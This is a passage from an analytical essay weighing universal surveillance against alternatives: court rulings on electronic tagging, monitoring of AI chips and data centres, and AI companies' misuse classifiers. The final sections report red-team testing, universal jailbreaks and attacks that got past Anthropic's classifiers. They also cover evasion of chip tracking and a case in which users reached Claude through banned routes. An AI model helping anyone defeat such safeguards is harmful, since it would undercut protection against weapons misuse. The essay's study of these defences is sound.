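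Women in Prison (2026), another charity, describes an unwell woman whose feet and ankles swelled after her release until the tag was far too tight. Probation staff decided she should go back to prison. The charity also heard repeatedly that women and their probation officers had few ways to challenge the tagging company, even when a woman's liberty was at stake. Charities mostly meet people who need help, so these accounts can't show how common such problems are.

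Better hardware would remove some of the burden. North Carolina's old device weighed half a pound and had to be plugged into a wall for two hours a day while worn. Officials have since replaced it with a lighter one that has a removable battery. A pendant would also avoid hurting the wearer's ankles. But a device can be a burden even when it isn't strapped to the body. *'Constantly on edge'* (2023), a report on the tagging of migrants in Britain, found that people who carried a device with no strap felt constantly alert and under surveillance, because they could be asked for a fingerprint at any moment.

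It is hard to say how much harm that feeling does. Two psychiatrists examined a Jamaican mechanic called Nelson, who was facing deportation. The one hired by his solicitors thought the tag had caused severe depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress. The one hired by the Home Office diagnosed a relatively minor adjustment disorder and expected him to get used to the tag.

### Fees and race in the United States

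Many American wearers also have to pay. In 2014 the broadcaster NPR found that every state except Hawaii charged for tags in at least some cases. ProPublica reported in 2019 that a company in St Louis was charging people $10 a day while they waited for trial. Someone who can't afford that may go into debt or back to jail without having been convicted.

Tagging also falls unevenly by race. Black people are about a quarter of the population of Cook County, Illinois, but in recent years they have been roughly three-quarters of the people tagged before trial. The gap could come from whom the police arrest as well as from whom judges tag, so it doesn't prove that judges treat similar defendants differently. Whatever the cause, Black defendants bear most of the burden of the tags and their false alarms.

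### How American courts have ruled

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. In *Grady v. North Carolina* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a state carries out a search when it attaches a device to a person's body, without consent, to track their movements. The Court did not decide whether the search was reasonable. That depends on all the circumstances, including the purpose of the search and how far it intrudes on the privacy a person can reasonably expect.

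North Carolina's supreme court has since ruled differently for different groups. In 2019 it ruled against lifetime tracking of people who were no longer under supervision and were monitored only because they were repeat sex offenders. According to Markham's *Satellite-Based Monitoring Is Unconstitutional for All Unsupervised Recidivists*, three things weighed against the state: no judge had assessed the individuals, a commission had refused every request to end the monitoring, and the state had offered no empirical evidence that the tracking protected anyone.

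In *State v. Hilton* (2021), the Supreme Court of North Carolina allowed lifetime tracking of people convicted of the most serious sexual offences. Donald Hilton had assaulted his niece while under supervision after prison, in a county he was not allowed to enter. The majority gave more weight to the gravity of such crimes and less to the offender's privacy. A dissenting judge in the lower court had objected that the state still had no evidence that its programme worked. Paul Newby, who dissented in 2019, wrote the majority opinion in 2021, so the change was probably partly due to who was on the court.

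The ten-year limit that North Carolina's lawmakers introduced that year has not ended lifetime orders either. In 2022 the state's Court of Appeals took the new law into account and still upheld a lifetime order for a man convicted of rape.

In 2019, Georgia's supreme court struck down a law that made some offenders wear a GPS device for life, and pay for it, even after they had finished their sentences. The judges called this a "patently unreasonable" search, according to Justia's summary, *Park v. Georgia*. Fox 5 Atlanta's *Georgia Court blocks lifelong GPS tracking of sex offenders* reports that they left lawmakers free to include GPS monitoring in a life sentence served partly on probation.

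Massachusetts goes furthest in requiring a separate decision about each person. Its highest court held in 2019 that tagging someone on probation is a search under the state constitution. Mitchell Hamline's *Commonwealth v. Roderick* (2022) describes a later case, in which a judge had tagged a convicted rapist and banned him from going within half a mile of his victim's home and workplace. The court ruled for the offender. He had no earlier sex offences, and according to the State Appellate Defender Office (2022), it wasn't clear that anyone had programmed the zone around the victim's home into the device. *Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court Announces Duration of GPS Monitoring Must Be Considered* (Kim, 2026) reports that the same court has since held that judges must also consider how long the monitoring will last.

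In another Massachusetts case, police used GPS data from a man on pretrial release to link him to an armed robbery. Criminal Legal News' *GPS Monitoring Unreasonable When It Doesn’t Further Any Governmental Interest* reports that a judge threw out the evidence because the man had agreed to tracking only to enforce the conditions of his release. The state's highest court upheld the decision. The ruling limits the reuse of tracking data for other purposes, but it also excluded evidence about a robbery.

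### How British courts have ruled

In Britain, the main protection is Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the right to respect for private life. An interference has to have a proper basis in law and a legitimate aim, and it has to be proportionate. Privacy International's *Two court judgments, one regulatory decision*, by a campaign group that gave evidence in the cases, sets out the four questions that judges ask about proportionality:

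1. Is the aim important enough to justify limiting a right?
2. Is there a rational connection between the measure and the aim?
3. Would something less intrusive do the job without unacceptably compromising the aim?
4. Do the likely benefits outweigh the harm to people's rights?

*R (on the application of Nelson) v Secretary of State* (2024) was the first case to test the GPS tagging of migrants. The Upper Tribunal held that the Home Office had acted unlawfully by failing to review Nelson's tag properly. During one period of 197 days, the tag had connected on only 11. Doughty Street Chambers' *Upper Tribunal gives judgment in first challenge to Home Office policy* quotes the judges' view that making him wear it then was "essentially pointless" and therefore disproportionate. They still found that the government could keep him on a working tag, because of the risk that he would abscond and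 the importance of immigration control, though they described the factors as finely balanced.

Two months later the High Court ruled on four more migrants' cases. According to EIN's *High Court finds Home Office’s electronic monitoring of migrants on immigration bail* (2024), the judge found that officials had failed to consider whether tagging would breach two of the claimants' rights, ignored one claimant's objections, and rejected objections without giving reasons. Everyone in the case accepted that preventing absconding and crime was important enough to justify some limit on privacy. The Home Office paid all four claimants. In 2025 it settled two appeals and agreed to delete the disputed location data, according to *Home Office Agrees to Settle GPS Electronic-Tagging Court of Appeal Case* (2025) by Duncan Lewis, the claimants' solicitors.

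The Information Commissioner's action concerned the Home Office's separate GPS pilot. The ICO (2024) found that the Home Office could not explain why the tracking was necessary or proportionate, or show that it had considered less intrusive methods. It ordered the Home Office to improve its policies for the data it still held and warned that any future tracking on the same basis would be unlawful. The Home Office rejected the finding (Trendall, 2024, *Home Office asylum seeker ankle tag-monitoring pilot 'highly intrusive', watchdog finds*).

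The government lost these cases mostly because it had not properly considered each person's circumstances, and it could keep tagging migrants if it did. Requiring individual consideration protects privacy less than campaigners wanted, but it takes a lot of work. In July 2023, when only a few thousand people were tagged, the Home Office was behind on 622 quarterly reviews. Reviewing eight billion people every quarter would mean 32 billion reviews a year. At ten minutes per review, that would take about three million full-time staff.

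### Could universal surveillance be lawful?

A compulsory freedom tag would almost certainly count as a search under *Grady*. A government's best argument would be that courts already allow some searches of people whom nobody suspects. The Supreme Court has approved random drug tests for school athletes, and in *City of Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000) it said that police could almost certainly set up a suitable roadblock to stop an imminent terrorist attack. But a roadblock delays drivers for a few minutes, while people would wear a freedom tag day and night, including at home, whether or not an attack was near. Robertson reports that the North Carolina judges upheld Hilton's tracking partly because it did not let officials "indiscriminately search unidentified individuals". A universal system would come very close to letting them do that.

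The aim would easily pass under the British questions. The government would find the third question harder, because it would have to explain why it would not be enough to monitor chips, AI services or DNA orders.

The fourth would depend on numbers that nobody has. Suppose an attack killing a billion people has a 1% chance of happening each year, and the system would halve that chance. It would save five million lives a year on average, and almost any burden would look proportionate. If the chance is one in a million, the system would save about 500 lives a year while filming eight billion people. A judge would have no good way to choose between these figures and might defer to the government. A system meant to stop an unprecedented attack has no record of stopping one, so the North Carolina court that wanted evidence in 2019 would have had little to examine.

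### The overcharging scandal

Courts can only judge what they find out about, and in Britain private companies hold much of the information. A witness told the UK Parliament that the country had relied very heavily on contractors to run the whole tagging system, whereas many European countries integrate tagging more closely with state probation.

In July 2013 Chris Grayling, then Justice Secretary, told MPs that G4S and Serco had been charging, in some cases for years, for people they were not monitoring. Some of these people had gone back to prison or left the country, some had never been tagged, and a few had died. Officials noticed this while preparing to tender new contracts. Grayling said contract managers had come across some of the problems as early as 2008, but nobody had done anything substantial about them.

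Serco repaid £68.5 million and G4S about £109 million. The Serious Fraud Office also investigated, and a subsidiary of each company accepted responsibility for fraud under an agreement that avoided a trial. Serco's subsidiary paid a £19.2 million penalty in 2019 and G4S's paid £38.5 million in 2020, plus costs. These penalties were for misleading the ministry about the contracts' profits, not for billing for people who had died. The prosecutions of five former executives collapsed, and Serco later won the contract again.

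The taxpayer got much of the money back, so oversight did eventually work. But the overcharging went on for years, even though the ministry had every reason to check its bills and only needed to establish whether a named person was wearing a tag. Nelson had a similar experience as a wearer, when the Home Office denied until the first day of the trial that his tag had stopped sending a signal. If the operator of a secret detection system exaggerated how many plots it found, that would be much harder to discover, because few outsiders could see the evidence.

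### Do people comply more when monitoring is fair?

Procedural justice is the idea that people are more willing to obey authorities who listen to them, explain decisions and treat them with respect. The psychologist Tom Tyler surveyed about 1,600 people in Chicago for *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) and interviewed half of them again a year later. Those who thought the authorities were fair were more likely to say they obeyed the law. But the influence may also run the other way, because people who obey the law may have more pleasant dealings with the police.

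Experiments have given mixed results. In Queensland, Mazerolle and colleagues (2013) had officers at randomly chosen breath-test operations follow a script to explain the purpose and invite drivers' views. Drivers who returned a questionnaire rated these officers as fairer and said they were more willing to comply. When MacQueen and Bradford (2015) tried something similar in Scotland, drivers' trust and satisfaction fell. Nagin and Telep (2017) reviewed the research and concluded that nobody had yet shown that fairer treatment causes people to break the law less.

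Giving tagged people reasons and answering their objections would still be worth trying, since it takes little effort and the courts require it anyway. In a universal system, fairness might matter most for its effect on how many people wear the tag, because someone would have to visit each person who resented it enough to refuse.

### What the public thinks

In 2023 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, asked 2,000 Americans whether the government should install cameras in every home to reduce domestic violence and other crime. Only 14% were in favour and about three-quarters were against. Support was 29% among people under 30. The cameras might have been more popular if the question had mentioned mass killing.

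Bostrom expects attitudes to change once cities have been destroyed, and polls after September 11 partly support him. In September 2001, 55% of Americans told the Pew Research Center that ordinary people would have to give up some civil liberties to curb terrorism. Ten years later, 40% thought so. But even in the weeks after the attacks, only about a quarter were willing to let the government monitor their own calls and emails, so people seem to have been thinking of other people's liberties. Losing several cities would be a far greater shock, though, and a government might need majority support only long enough to pass the law.

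### For and against including everyone

Surveillance could be fairer if it applied to everyone. If everyone wore a tag, it would carry no stigma, and nobody would lose a job for having one. Powerful people would be tagged too, so they would have a reason to care about false alarms. In a 1949 Supreme Court case, *Railway Express Agency v. New York*, Justice Robert Jackson argued more generally that the best practical protection against arbitrary government is to make officials impose on everyone the rules they would impose on a minority.

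This argument is strong as long as there are no exemptions, but ministers, spies and soldiers would have plausible reasons to ask for them, since a camera round the neck would record state secrets. Exempting them would also leave a dangerous gap. The FBI concluded, for example, that the anthrax letters of 2001 came from a scientist at a US Army laboratory. Tagging everyone would end the disparity in who wears a tag, but if the AI or the officers were quicker to suspect some groups, people in those groups would be visited more often.

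The strongest objection to freedom tags is that nobody could avoid them. Mark could have avoided his tag by not stealing, and it will come off when his order ends. Obeying the law would not spare anyone a freedom tag, and under a worldwide system nobody could escape it by emigrating. Bostrom could reply that the victims of an engineered pandemic would not have consented or had anywhere to go either. That is true, but the pandemic is only a possibility, while everyone would be under surveillance from the first day.

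People might also stop doing harmless things. John Edwards, then the Information Commissioner, warned that round-the-clock location data can reveal someone's religion, sexuality or health, and that uncertainty about its use can inhibit everyday life. Jonathon Penney found in a 2016 study that traffic to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects dropped abruptly after Edward Snowden exposed American internet surveillance in 2013, even though reading them was legal.

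The effects may last for decades. Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2021) compared East German counties on either side of regional borders, where the Stasi, the secret police, had recruited different numbers of informers. Long after the Stasi had gone, people in the counties with more informers trusted each other and public institutions less. Bostrom hopes that surveillance would increase trust by making crime rare. The Stasi served a dictatorship and its informers were friends and colleagues, so a well-run system of machines might do less damage. But it would monitor far more than the informers did, including every meeting where people planned to vote out or protest against the government that controlled it.

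## Can monitoring computer chips and data centres do the job instead?

Monitoring chips and data centres can help a government find out who is building the most powerful AI models, and it intrudes on far fewer people than a freedom tag would. But it can't show what someone does with a finished model, and it is little use against a weapon that people can make without AI.

Compute monitoring means tracking the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run advanced AI. Companies and governments already do some of this, mostly to keep American chips out of China rather than to prevent mass killing.

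### Why chips are easier to watch than people

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) gives four reasons to govern AI through its hardware. Large clusters of chips are easy to detect because they fill warehouses and use as much electricity as a town. A supplier can refuse to sell a chip, whereas anyone who has an algorithm can copy it. Officials can count chips and measure how much work they do. Finally, very few companies can make the chips. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced ones, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

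Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, worked out how inspectors could check whether a developer had secretly trained a large model:

1. Each chip occasionally stores a fingerprint of the model it is working on.
2. The developer keeps a record of its training runs, including the data and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random, read the fingerprints, and rerun small parts of the training to check that the record explains them.
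4. Inspectors use suppliers' records to check that the developer hasn't hidden any chips.

Random checks work well on chips because a large training run needs many of them. Suppose a developer uses 1% of its chips for a secret run. If inspectors check 300 chips at random, the chance that they all miss the run is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The inspectors therefore have about a 95% chance of finding it, whether the developer owns 30,000 chips or 3 million. If one person in a million were plotting, officials would have to examine about 3 million people to have the same chance of picking even one plotter, and they would still have to recognise him.

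The measures that governments use today are simpler than Shavit's.

### Reporting rules based on training compute

Some laws require developers to report or publish information about a model if training it took more than a certain number of arithmetic operations. A common estimate multiplies the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) by the tokens (fragments of text) in its training data, and then by six. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives:

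6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, can do about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second at 40% of its peak speed. At that rate, 16,000 of them would finish the training in 65 days.

| Law | Threshold (operations) | Time for 16,000 chips to reach it | Is the example model above it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | 18 days | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | 6 months | No |
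| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | 10²⁶ | 6 months | No |

In the EU, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross the threshold. The developer must then assess and reduce the model's most serious risks, though it can argue that the model doesn't pose them. California requires developers above its threshold to publish information about each new model and report critical safety incidents. The largest developers must also publish how they manage catastrophic risks.

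A fixed threshold becomes less useful as training methods improve. Suppose a model takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and a developer then finds a way to train an equally capable one with a fifth as many. The new model takes 6 × 10²⁵ operations, below California's threshold. The law would still apply to the developer if any of its other models exceeded the threshold, but the duties that apply to each new frontier model would not cover this one.

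Regulators also rely largely on the developer to report how much computing power each model used, though they could compare that figure with the developer's chip purchases and electricity bills.

### Customer checks by cloud companies

A developer can rent chips from a cloud company instead of owning them. A know-your-customer check is meant to establish who is renting them. The United States introduced a broad version in November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports.

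Suppose a data centre in Malaysia wants to rent 1,000 H100s to a company in Singapore. Under the rule, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains it, the check would go roughly like this:

1. The data centre finds out who owns the customer and where its ultimate parent company has its headquarters.
2. If the parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, the data centre adds up the computing power it provides to all such companies. It has to include any other data centres that share the work with it.
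3. If the total is over 12 million units of "total processing performance", suppliers need a licence to send it advanced chips for that use.

An H100 scores about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s and the order for 1,000 would exceed it. On the same assumptions as before, 760 chips would take just over a year to do 10²⁵ operations and more than ten years to do 10²⁶. The limit therefore allows a lot of ordinary work but makes it hard to train a frontier model in one place. A customer might get round it by renting 700 chips from each of several unconnected companies, though splitting the training between them would be slower and harder.

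Data centres that were already over the limit have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts, such as those used by online shops.

These checks cover where a company is based and who controls it. They would do little to identify a person planning mass murder, since an American with a clean record and a credit card would pass them.

### Location verification, a tag for chips

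Location verification is the closest parallel to electronic monitoring, because both need a device to report where it is and somebody to act if it is in the wrong place.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence system estimates a chip's location from data that servers send back and from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). A signal in optical fibre covers only about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be. Suppose a trusted server in Singapore sends a chip a message and gets a signed reply ten milliseconds later. The signal can have travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of Singapore and can't be in mainland China. A slow reply proves much less, since the network may just be busy.

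| | Mark's tag | A chip that reports its location |
|---|---|---|
| What is a breach? | Being out during his curfew | Being in a country where the rules don't allow it |
| Why might the signal stop innocently? | A faulty base unit | Maintenance, a power cut or a blocked connection |
| How could someone cheat? | Cut the strap | Copy the chip's secret key, so that another machine can answer for it |
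| Who has to respond? | His probation officer | The chipmaker, the Commerce Department or a foreign government |

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence system covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would make the system mandatory for "neoclouds" (companies that rent out its chips) outside the United States. But Nvidia sells millions of data-centre chips a year, so most of them are probably not covered. Tagging in England and Wales has a similar problem because some people who should have a tag don't, although most of the uncovered chips were never required to report.

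Congress is considering a broader requirement in the Chip Security Act, which would require exporters to have some way of verifying where advanced chips are. The methods it allows range from a company's own statement about where its chips are to a signal from the chip itself. In mid-November the Act was one of three chip-security bills that the Senate might add to its annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The version that a House committee passed in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement (quoted in Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026).

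Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that the bill allows "periodic" inspections, which may give the owner time to move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrive. This is a good objection, and Shavit's arithmetic also depends on the owner not knowing which chips the inspectors will examine.

Chipmakers have given mixed answers on whether tracking can work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible" in March. Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do it. Nvidia did not respond when journalists asked about his account.

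### Smuggled chips and the Megaspeed case

On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China. He had not acknowledged this before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export rules, according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026).

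Nobody has established how many chips went missing. Senators pressed Huang on how many had gone to Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that US officials suspect of passing them to China, but he gave no clear answer. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, describes the warning signs, drawing partly on *New York Times* reporting. In late 2023, three weeks after the United States blocked sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated, a newly created Singaporean entity became Megaspeed's owner. Four days later, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers and no experience of running data centres, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash, but it went on to buy billions of dollars' worth of AI chips.

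A reporting rule for training runs would not have exposed any of this, because Megaspeed was renting out chips rather than building models. A serious customer check might have, since a company with almost no money and a new owner is an obvious risk. Location verification could have helped if somebody moved the chips to China. It would have shown nothing wrong if the chips stayed in Southeast Asia and Chinese companies used them over the internet, which is the gap the November rule is meant to close.

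As with tagging, an alarm didn't guarantee an effective response. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers. Huang said he did not know at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that he could not be held responsible for his customers' sales. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he wrote to the senators that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

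### False alarms

Chip monitoring should produce far fewer false alarms for each true one than universal surveillance, because smuggled chips are far more common among chips than plotters are among people. Suppose 2% of 100,000 monitored chips have been smuggled into a forbidden country, and the system flags 90% of those and 1% of the rest. It flags 1,800 smuggled chips and 980 others, so about 65% of its alarms are true. If one person in a million were a plotter, a system that flagged only 0.1% of innocent people would still be right in only about one alarm in a thousand.

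These percentages are invented, and Nvidia has published no error rate. But whatever the rate, false alarms would be easier to resolve. A server often contains eight chips, so one faulty connection may explain eight alarms, and an inspector can find out by going to look, without having to judge anyone's intentions.

Training thresholds are different, because nearly all the developers who cross them have no wish to kill anyone. If the aim is to find plotters, almost every report is a false alarm. That is tolerable when the consequence is paperwork for a large company, but it makes the reports more useful for identifying developers who need closer oversight than for identifying dangerous ones.

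### Evasion

One big advantage of compute monitoring over tagging a would-be killer is that it relies mostly on companies that can be deterred. A cloud provider or chip dealer wants to stay in business and may refuse a suspicious order for fear of losing its supply. The November rule also threatens penalties, such as import restrictions, against countries that tolerate evasion.

Deterrence has not been enough to stop smuggling. Once a chip is in China, American officials can't easily recover it. They can prosecute dealers within their reach and cut off further supplies, but the chip may keep working for years. The authorities do have more time than they would in Bostrom's scenario, because a frontier training run usually takes weeks or months. A warning that arrives after 20 hours, Serco's average for a breach pack, could still be useful.

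Chips from rival suppliers are harder to monitor. The Chinese company Huawei makes its own AI chips, and an American law can't require those to report to the US government. Monitoring every large cluster would need China's agreement, or at least some way to find undeclared data centres from their power use and construction.

Better algorithms weaken chip monitoring even if nobody cheats. Suppose the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls sixfold each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁵ in about 15 months and 10²³ in less than four years, when 64 H100s could train it in about six weeks. Regulators could keep lowering the threshold, but they would soon be monitoring universities and ordinary businesses.

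### Mission creep

Fleet Intelligence has already undergone rapid mission creep. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Nvidia announced it in December 2025 as a tool for customers to monitor their chips' performance. The company confirmed that it could indicate which country a chip was in but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling. Within a year, Nvidia had made it compulsory for some customers, government auditors were using its records, and Huang was presenting it to senators as a defence against smugglers.

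The American rules have also expanded beyond chip sales to China, and now cover chip rentals by Chinese-owned companies anywhere. Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. But the same rule formally scrapped the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the government never enforced.

Recording what people do with chips would be more worrying than recording where the chips are. A system like Shavit's would let inspectors examine a developer's code and data, and a government could use that access to steal trade secrets or find out which dissidents were using AI. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing alone, partly for reasons of privacy. That limit will become harder to defend as algorithms improve, because dangerous models may eventually need only small-scale computing.

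### Cost

The direct cost would be small. If a global scheme covered 10 million chips at $100 each per year, it would cost $1 billion a year, about a thousandth of what freedom tags would cost on Bostrom's figure. If the chips were in 5,000 data centres and two inspectors spent two days at each of them every three months, about 360 full-time inspectors could do the work. Even if these guesses are ten times too low, the cost would be small compared with what companies spend on the chips.

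The indirect costs could be much larger. A Malaysian cloud company that waits months for a licence may lose customers to an American competitor, and buyers who dislike the conditions may turn to Chinese chips. If enough buyers switched, the United States would be able to track fewer chips than it can today.

### Legitimacy

Anyone who owns 16,000 chips has little reasonable expectation of keeping the chips' location private. Compute monitoring doesn't film anyone at home, and the businesses it covers can choose to do something else. It would therefore be a strong candidate when British courts ask whether a less intrusive method was available, provided that it achieved enough of the same aim.

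Foreign governments have better grounds for complaint. The November rule restricts five countries whose voters had no say in it, while companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from the licence requirement for those countries if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). That may make sense for export control, but a system to protect everyone from catastrophe would look fairer if it applied to American companies too. An international body could run it, though China and the United States would both have to let inspectors into some of their most sensitive buildings.

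Leaving enforcement to companies is another weakness, and McGuire argues that the Megaspeed affair shows the danger. British ministers had a similar problem when their tagging contractors billed them for people who were not being monitored. Nvidia earns money by selling chips, so it has a reason not to scrutinise too closely a customer who wants billions of dollars' worth. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, asking whether such companies could be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight".

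### What chips can't show

The main limit of compute monitoring is that it tracks who can build a powerful model, but someone who wants to kill people can use a model that somebody else has built. Running a model for one person takes far fewer chips than training it, and if the developer has published the parameters, an attacker may be able to run it on hardware that no threshold would cover.

Biological work is especially hard to monitor this way. In 2023 President Biden's executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousand times lower than the one for other models. Reaching even that lower threshold takes only 64 chips running for six weeks, as in the earlier example. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Much of the work of making a pathogen also happens in laboratories, which chip monitoring does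 not cover.

Supporters can reply that fewer uncontrolled frontier models would still mean fewer opportunities for misuse. Suppose ten developers each have a model that could help someone design a pathogen, and each model has a 5% chance per year of leaking through theft or carelessness. The chance that at least one leaks in a given year is 40%, compared with 14% if there are only three developers. Monitoring could help keep the number of such developers down, and governments would learn from it which companies' security to inspect.

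This is a good argument for using compute monitoring to gain time. As training gets cheaper, more developers will reach the same level, and a model that has escaped once can be copied indefinitely. But a delay of even two or three years could be valuable if governments used it to stockpile vaccines and improve air filtration. Monitoring chips might delay the discovery of a black ball like "easy nukes" if AI were going to make that discovery, but it would not stop people from using the discovery afterwards.

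## Can AI companies and DNA suppliers detect misuse instead?

AI companies and DNA suppliers can refuse a dangerous request, whereas an ankle tag can only report a breach. They also check only their own customers, and mostly when a customer asks for something relevant. But an attacker may be able to avoid these checks by running a published AI model on his own hardware, or by ordering DNA from a company that doesn't screen its orders.

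### How an AI company checks its customers

A customer who uses a model on the developer's servers has to send it every question, so the developer can check both the questions and the answers. This is API-level monitoring, named after the interface that connects customers' software to the model. At the largest companies it has roughly five stages:

1. Classifiers, automated systems that sort text into harmless and dangerous, check requests and answers and block some of them.
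2. Staff review accounts that look suspicious.
3. The company bans users who break its rules.
4. It tells other companies or the authorities about serious cases.
5. Customers with a legitimate need can apply for looser checks.

*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), by Claude's developer Anthropic, describes a case that went through the first four stages. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research, at a military institute, aimed to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Investigators found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The company banned the accounts, helped take down the networks that carried the traffic, and shared its findings with other AI companies and government authorities. The operator returned within days,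 and later used more permissive models for questions that Claude would refuse.

Anthropic doesn't claim that any of the researchers in its five published biological cases meant harm, and similar experiments could help scientists develop vaccines. The company could tell that someone had broken its rules, much as Serco can tell that Mark missed his curfew, but not why the person wanted the answer.

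OpenAI described similar checks when it released GPT-5 in 2025. A fast classifier picked out conversations about biology, and a slower model judged whether the answer was dangerous. The company said it might ban users and, in extreme cases, notify the police. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, an essay comparing four developers, found decent evidence that the safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic were fairly robust. Google DeepMind used classifiers too, but its report contained almost no information about how well they worked.

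Deciding whether to call the police is harder than deciding whether to block a question. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a user in British Columbia over conversations about gun violence. Staff considered telling the police but concluded there was no evidence of a credible and imminent plan. In February 2026 the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, and OpenAI then said it would change its rules for referring cases. As with Sudesh Amman in London, monitoring had picked up a warning sign and people had to decide what it meant. A lower threshold might have brought the police in earlier, but it would also have sent them reports about many people who were writing fiction or venting.

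### How often the classifiers are wrong

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), by Anthropic's own researchers, reports the most detailed published error rates. An earlier version of the company's system refused 0.38% of real traffic and added 23% to computing costs. The newest version flagged 0.05%, or one exchange in 2,000, when the researchers ran it on real traffic without blocking anything.

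The 0.05% is the share of all exchanges that the system flagged, rightly or wrongly. Since very few people ask how to build a weapon, it is probably close to the false-alarm rate. For a company handling a billion exchanges a day, the improvement would cut wrongful refusals from about 3.8 million a day to about 500,000.

Much of the improvement came from how the researchers arranged the checks. The earlier system examined the question and the answer separately, so an answer in veiled language could look harmless, but a newer classifier reads the two together. To save money, the researchers then put a cheap classifier in front of the expensive one. In one version, the cheap classifier sent about 10% of traffic on for a closer look, and many false alarms were acceptable because it didn't refuse anything itself. They also added "probes", simple formulas that use numbers the AI model has already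 calculated while writing its answer.

The table compares the versions. An attack counts as a serious weakness if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

| Version | Computing cost (earlier system = 1) | Serious weaknesses per million test queries |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer checked separately | 1 | 19 |
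| Question and answer read together | 1.5 | 9 |
| Cheap classifier first | 0.3 | 9 |
| Cheap classifier first, with probes | under 0.04 | lowest of the four |

If the earlier system's 23% is the right starting point, the newest version adds less than 1% to computing costs. The evidence on security is weaker than the table suggests, because the counts are small. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in the first version and two in the second, which received about a third as many queries. If both versions were equally weak, we would expect about four in the second, so the lower count could be luck.

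In more than 1,700 hours of attempts on the newest version, nobody found a "universal jailbreak", here meaning an attack that got answers to all eight questions as detailed as an unprotected model's. If testers find such attacks at a constant average rate, we can be 95% confident only that finding one takes more than about 570 hours on average. Five people working full time would reach that total in about three weeks. Expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the version without probes, though Cunningham and colleagues say this took substantial effort and automated tools.

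An attacker who gets past the safeguards may also receive worse help. Two attacks of the kind that beat the earlier system cut Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74% to 49% in one case and 32% in the other, where guessing would score about 25%. A real attacker also risks losing his account while he experiments. Time's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* reports that Anthropic removes users who consistently try to defeat its safeguards. It also reports that Anthropic paid $25,000 to a researcher who reported a universal jailbreak.

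The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that for eleven months, until April 2026, Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on conversations with about 50,000 people who were helping to train and test its models. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging of flagged traffic.

An AI review later marked 1,197 of these conversations as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from attempts to test the models. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, so the gap probably did little harm. But these users should have been monitored and weren't, like the people in England and Wales who had a monitoring order but no tag. Anthropic said the discovery made it more likely that other similar problems existed.

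### One model with two levels of access

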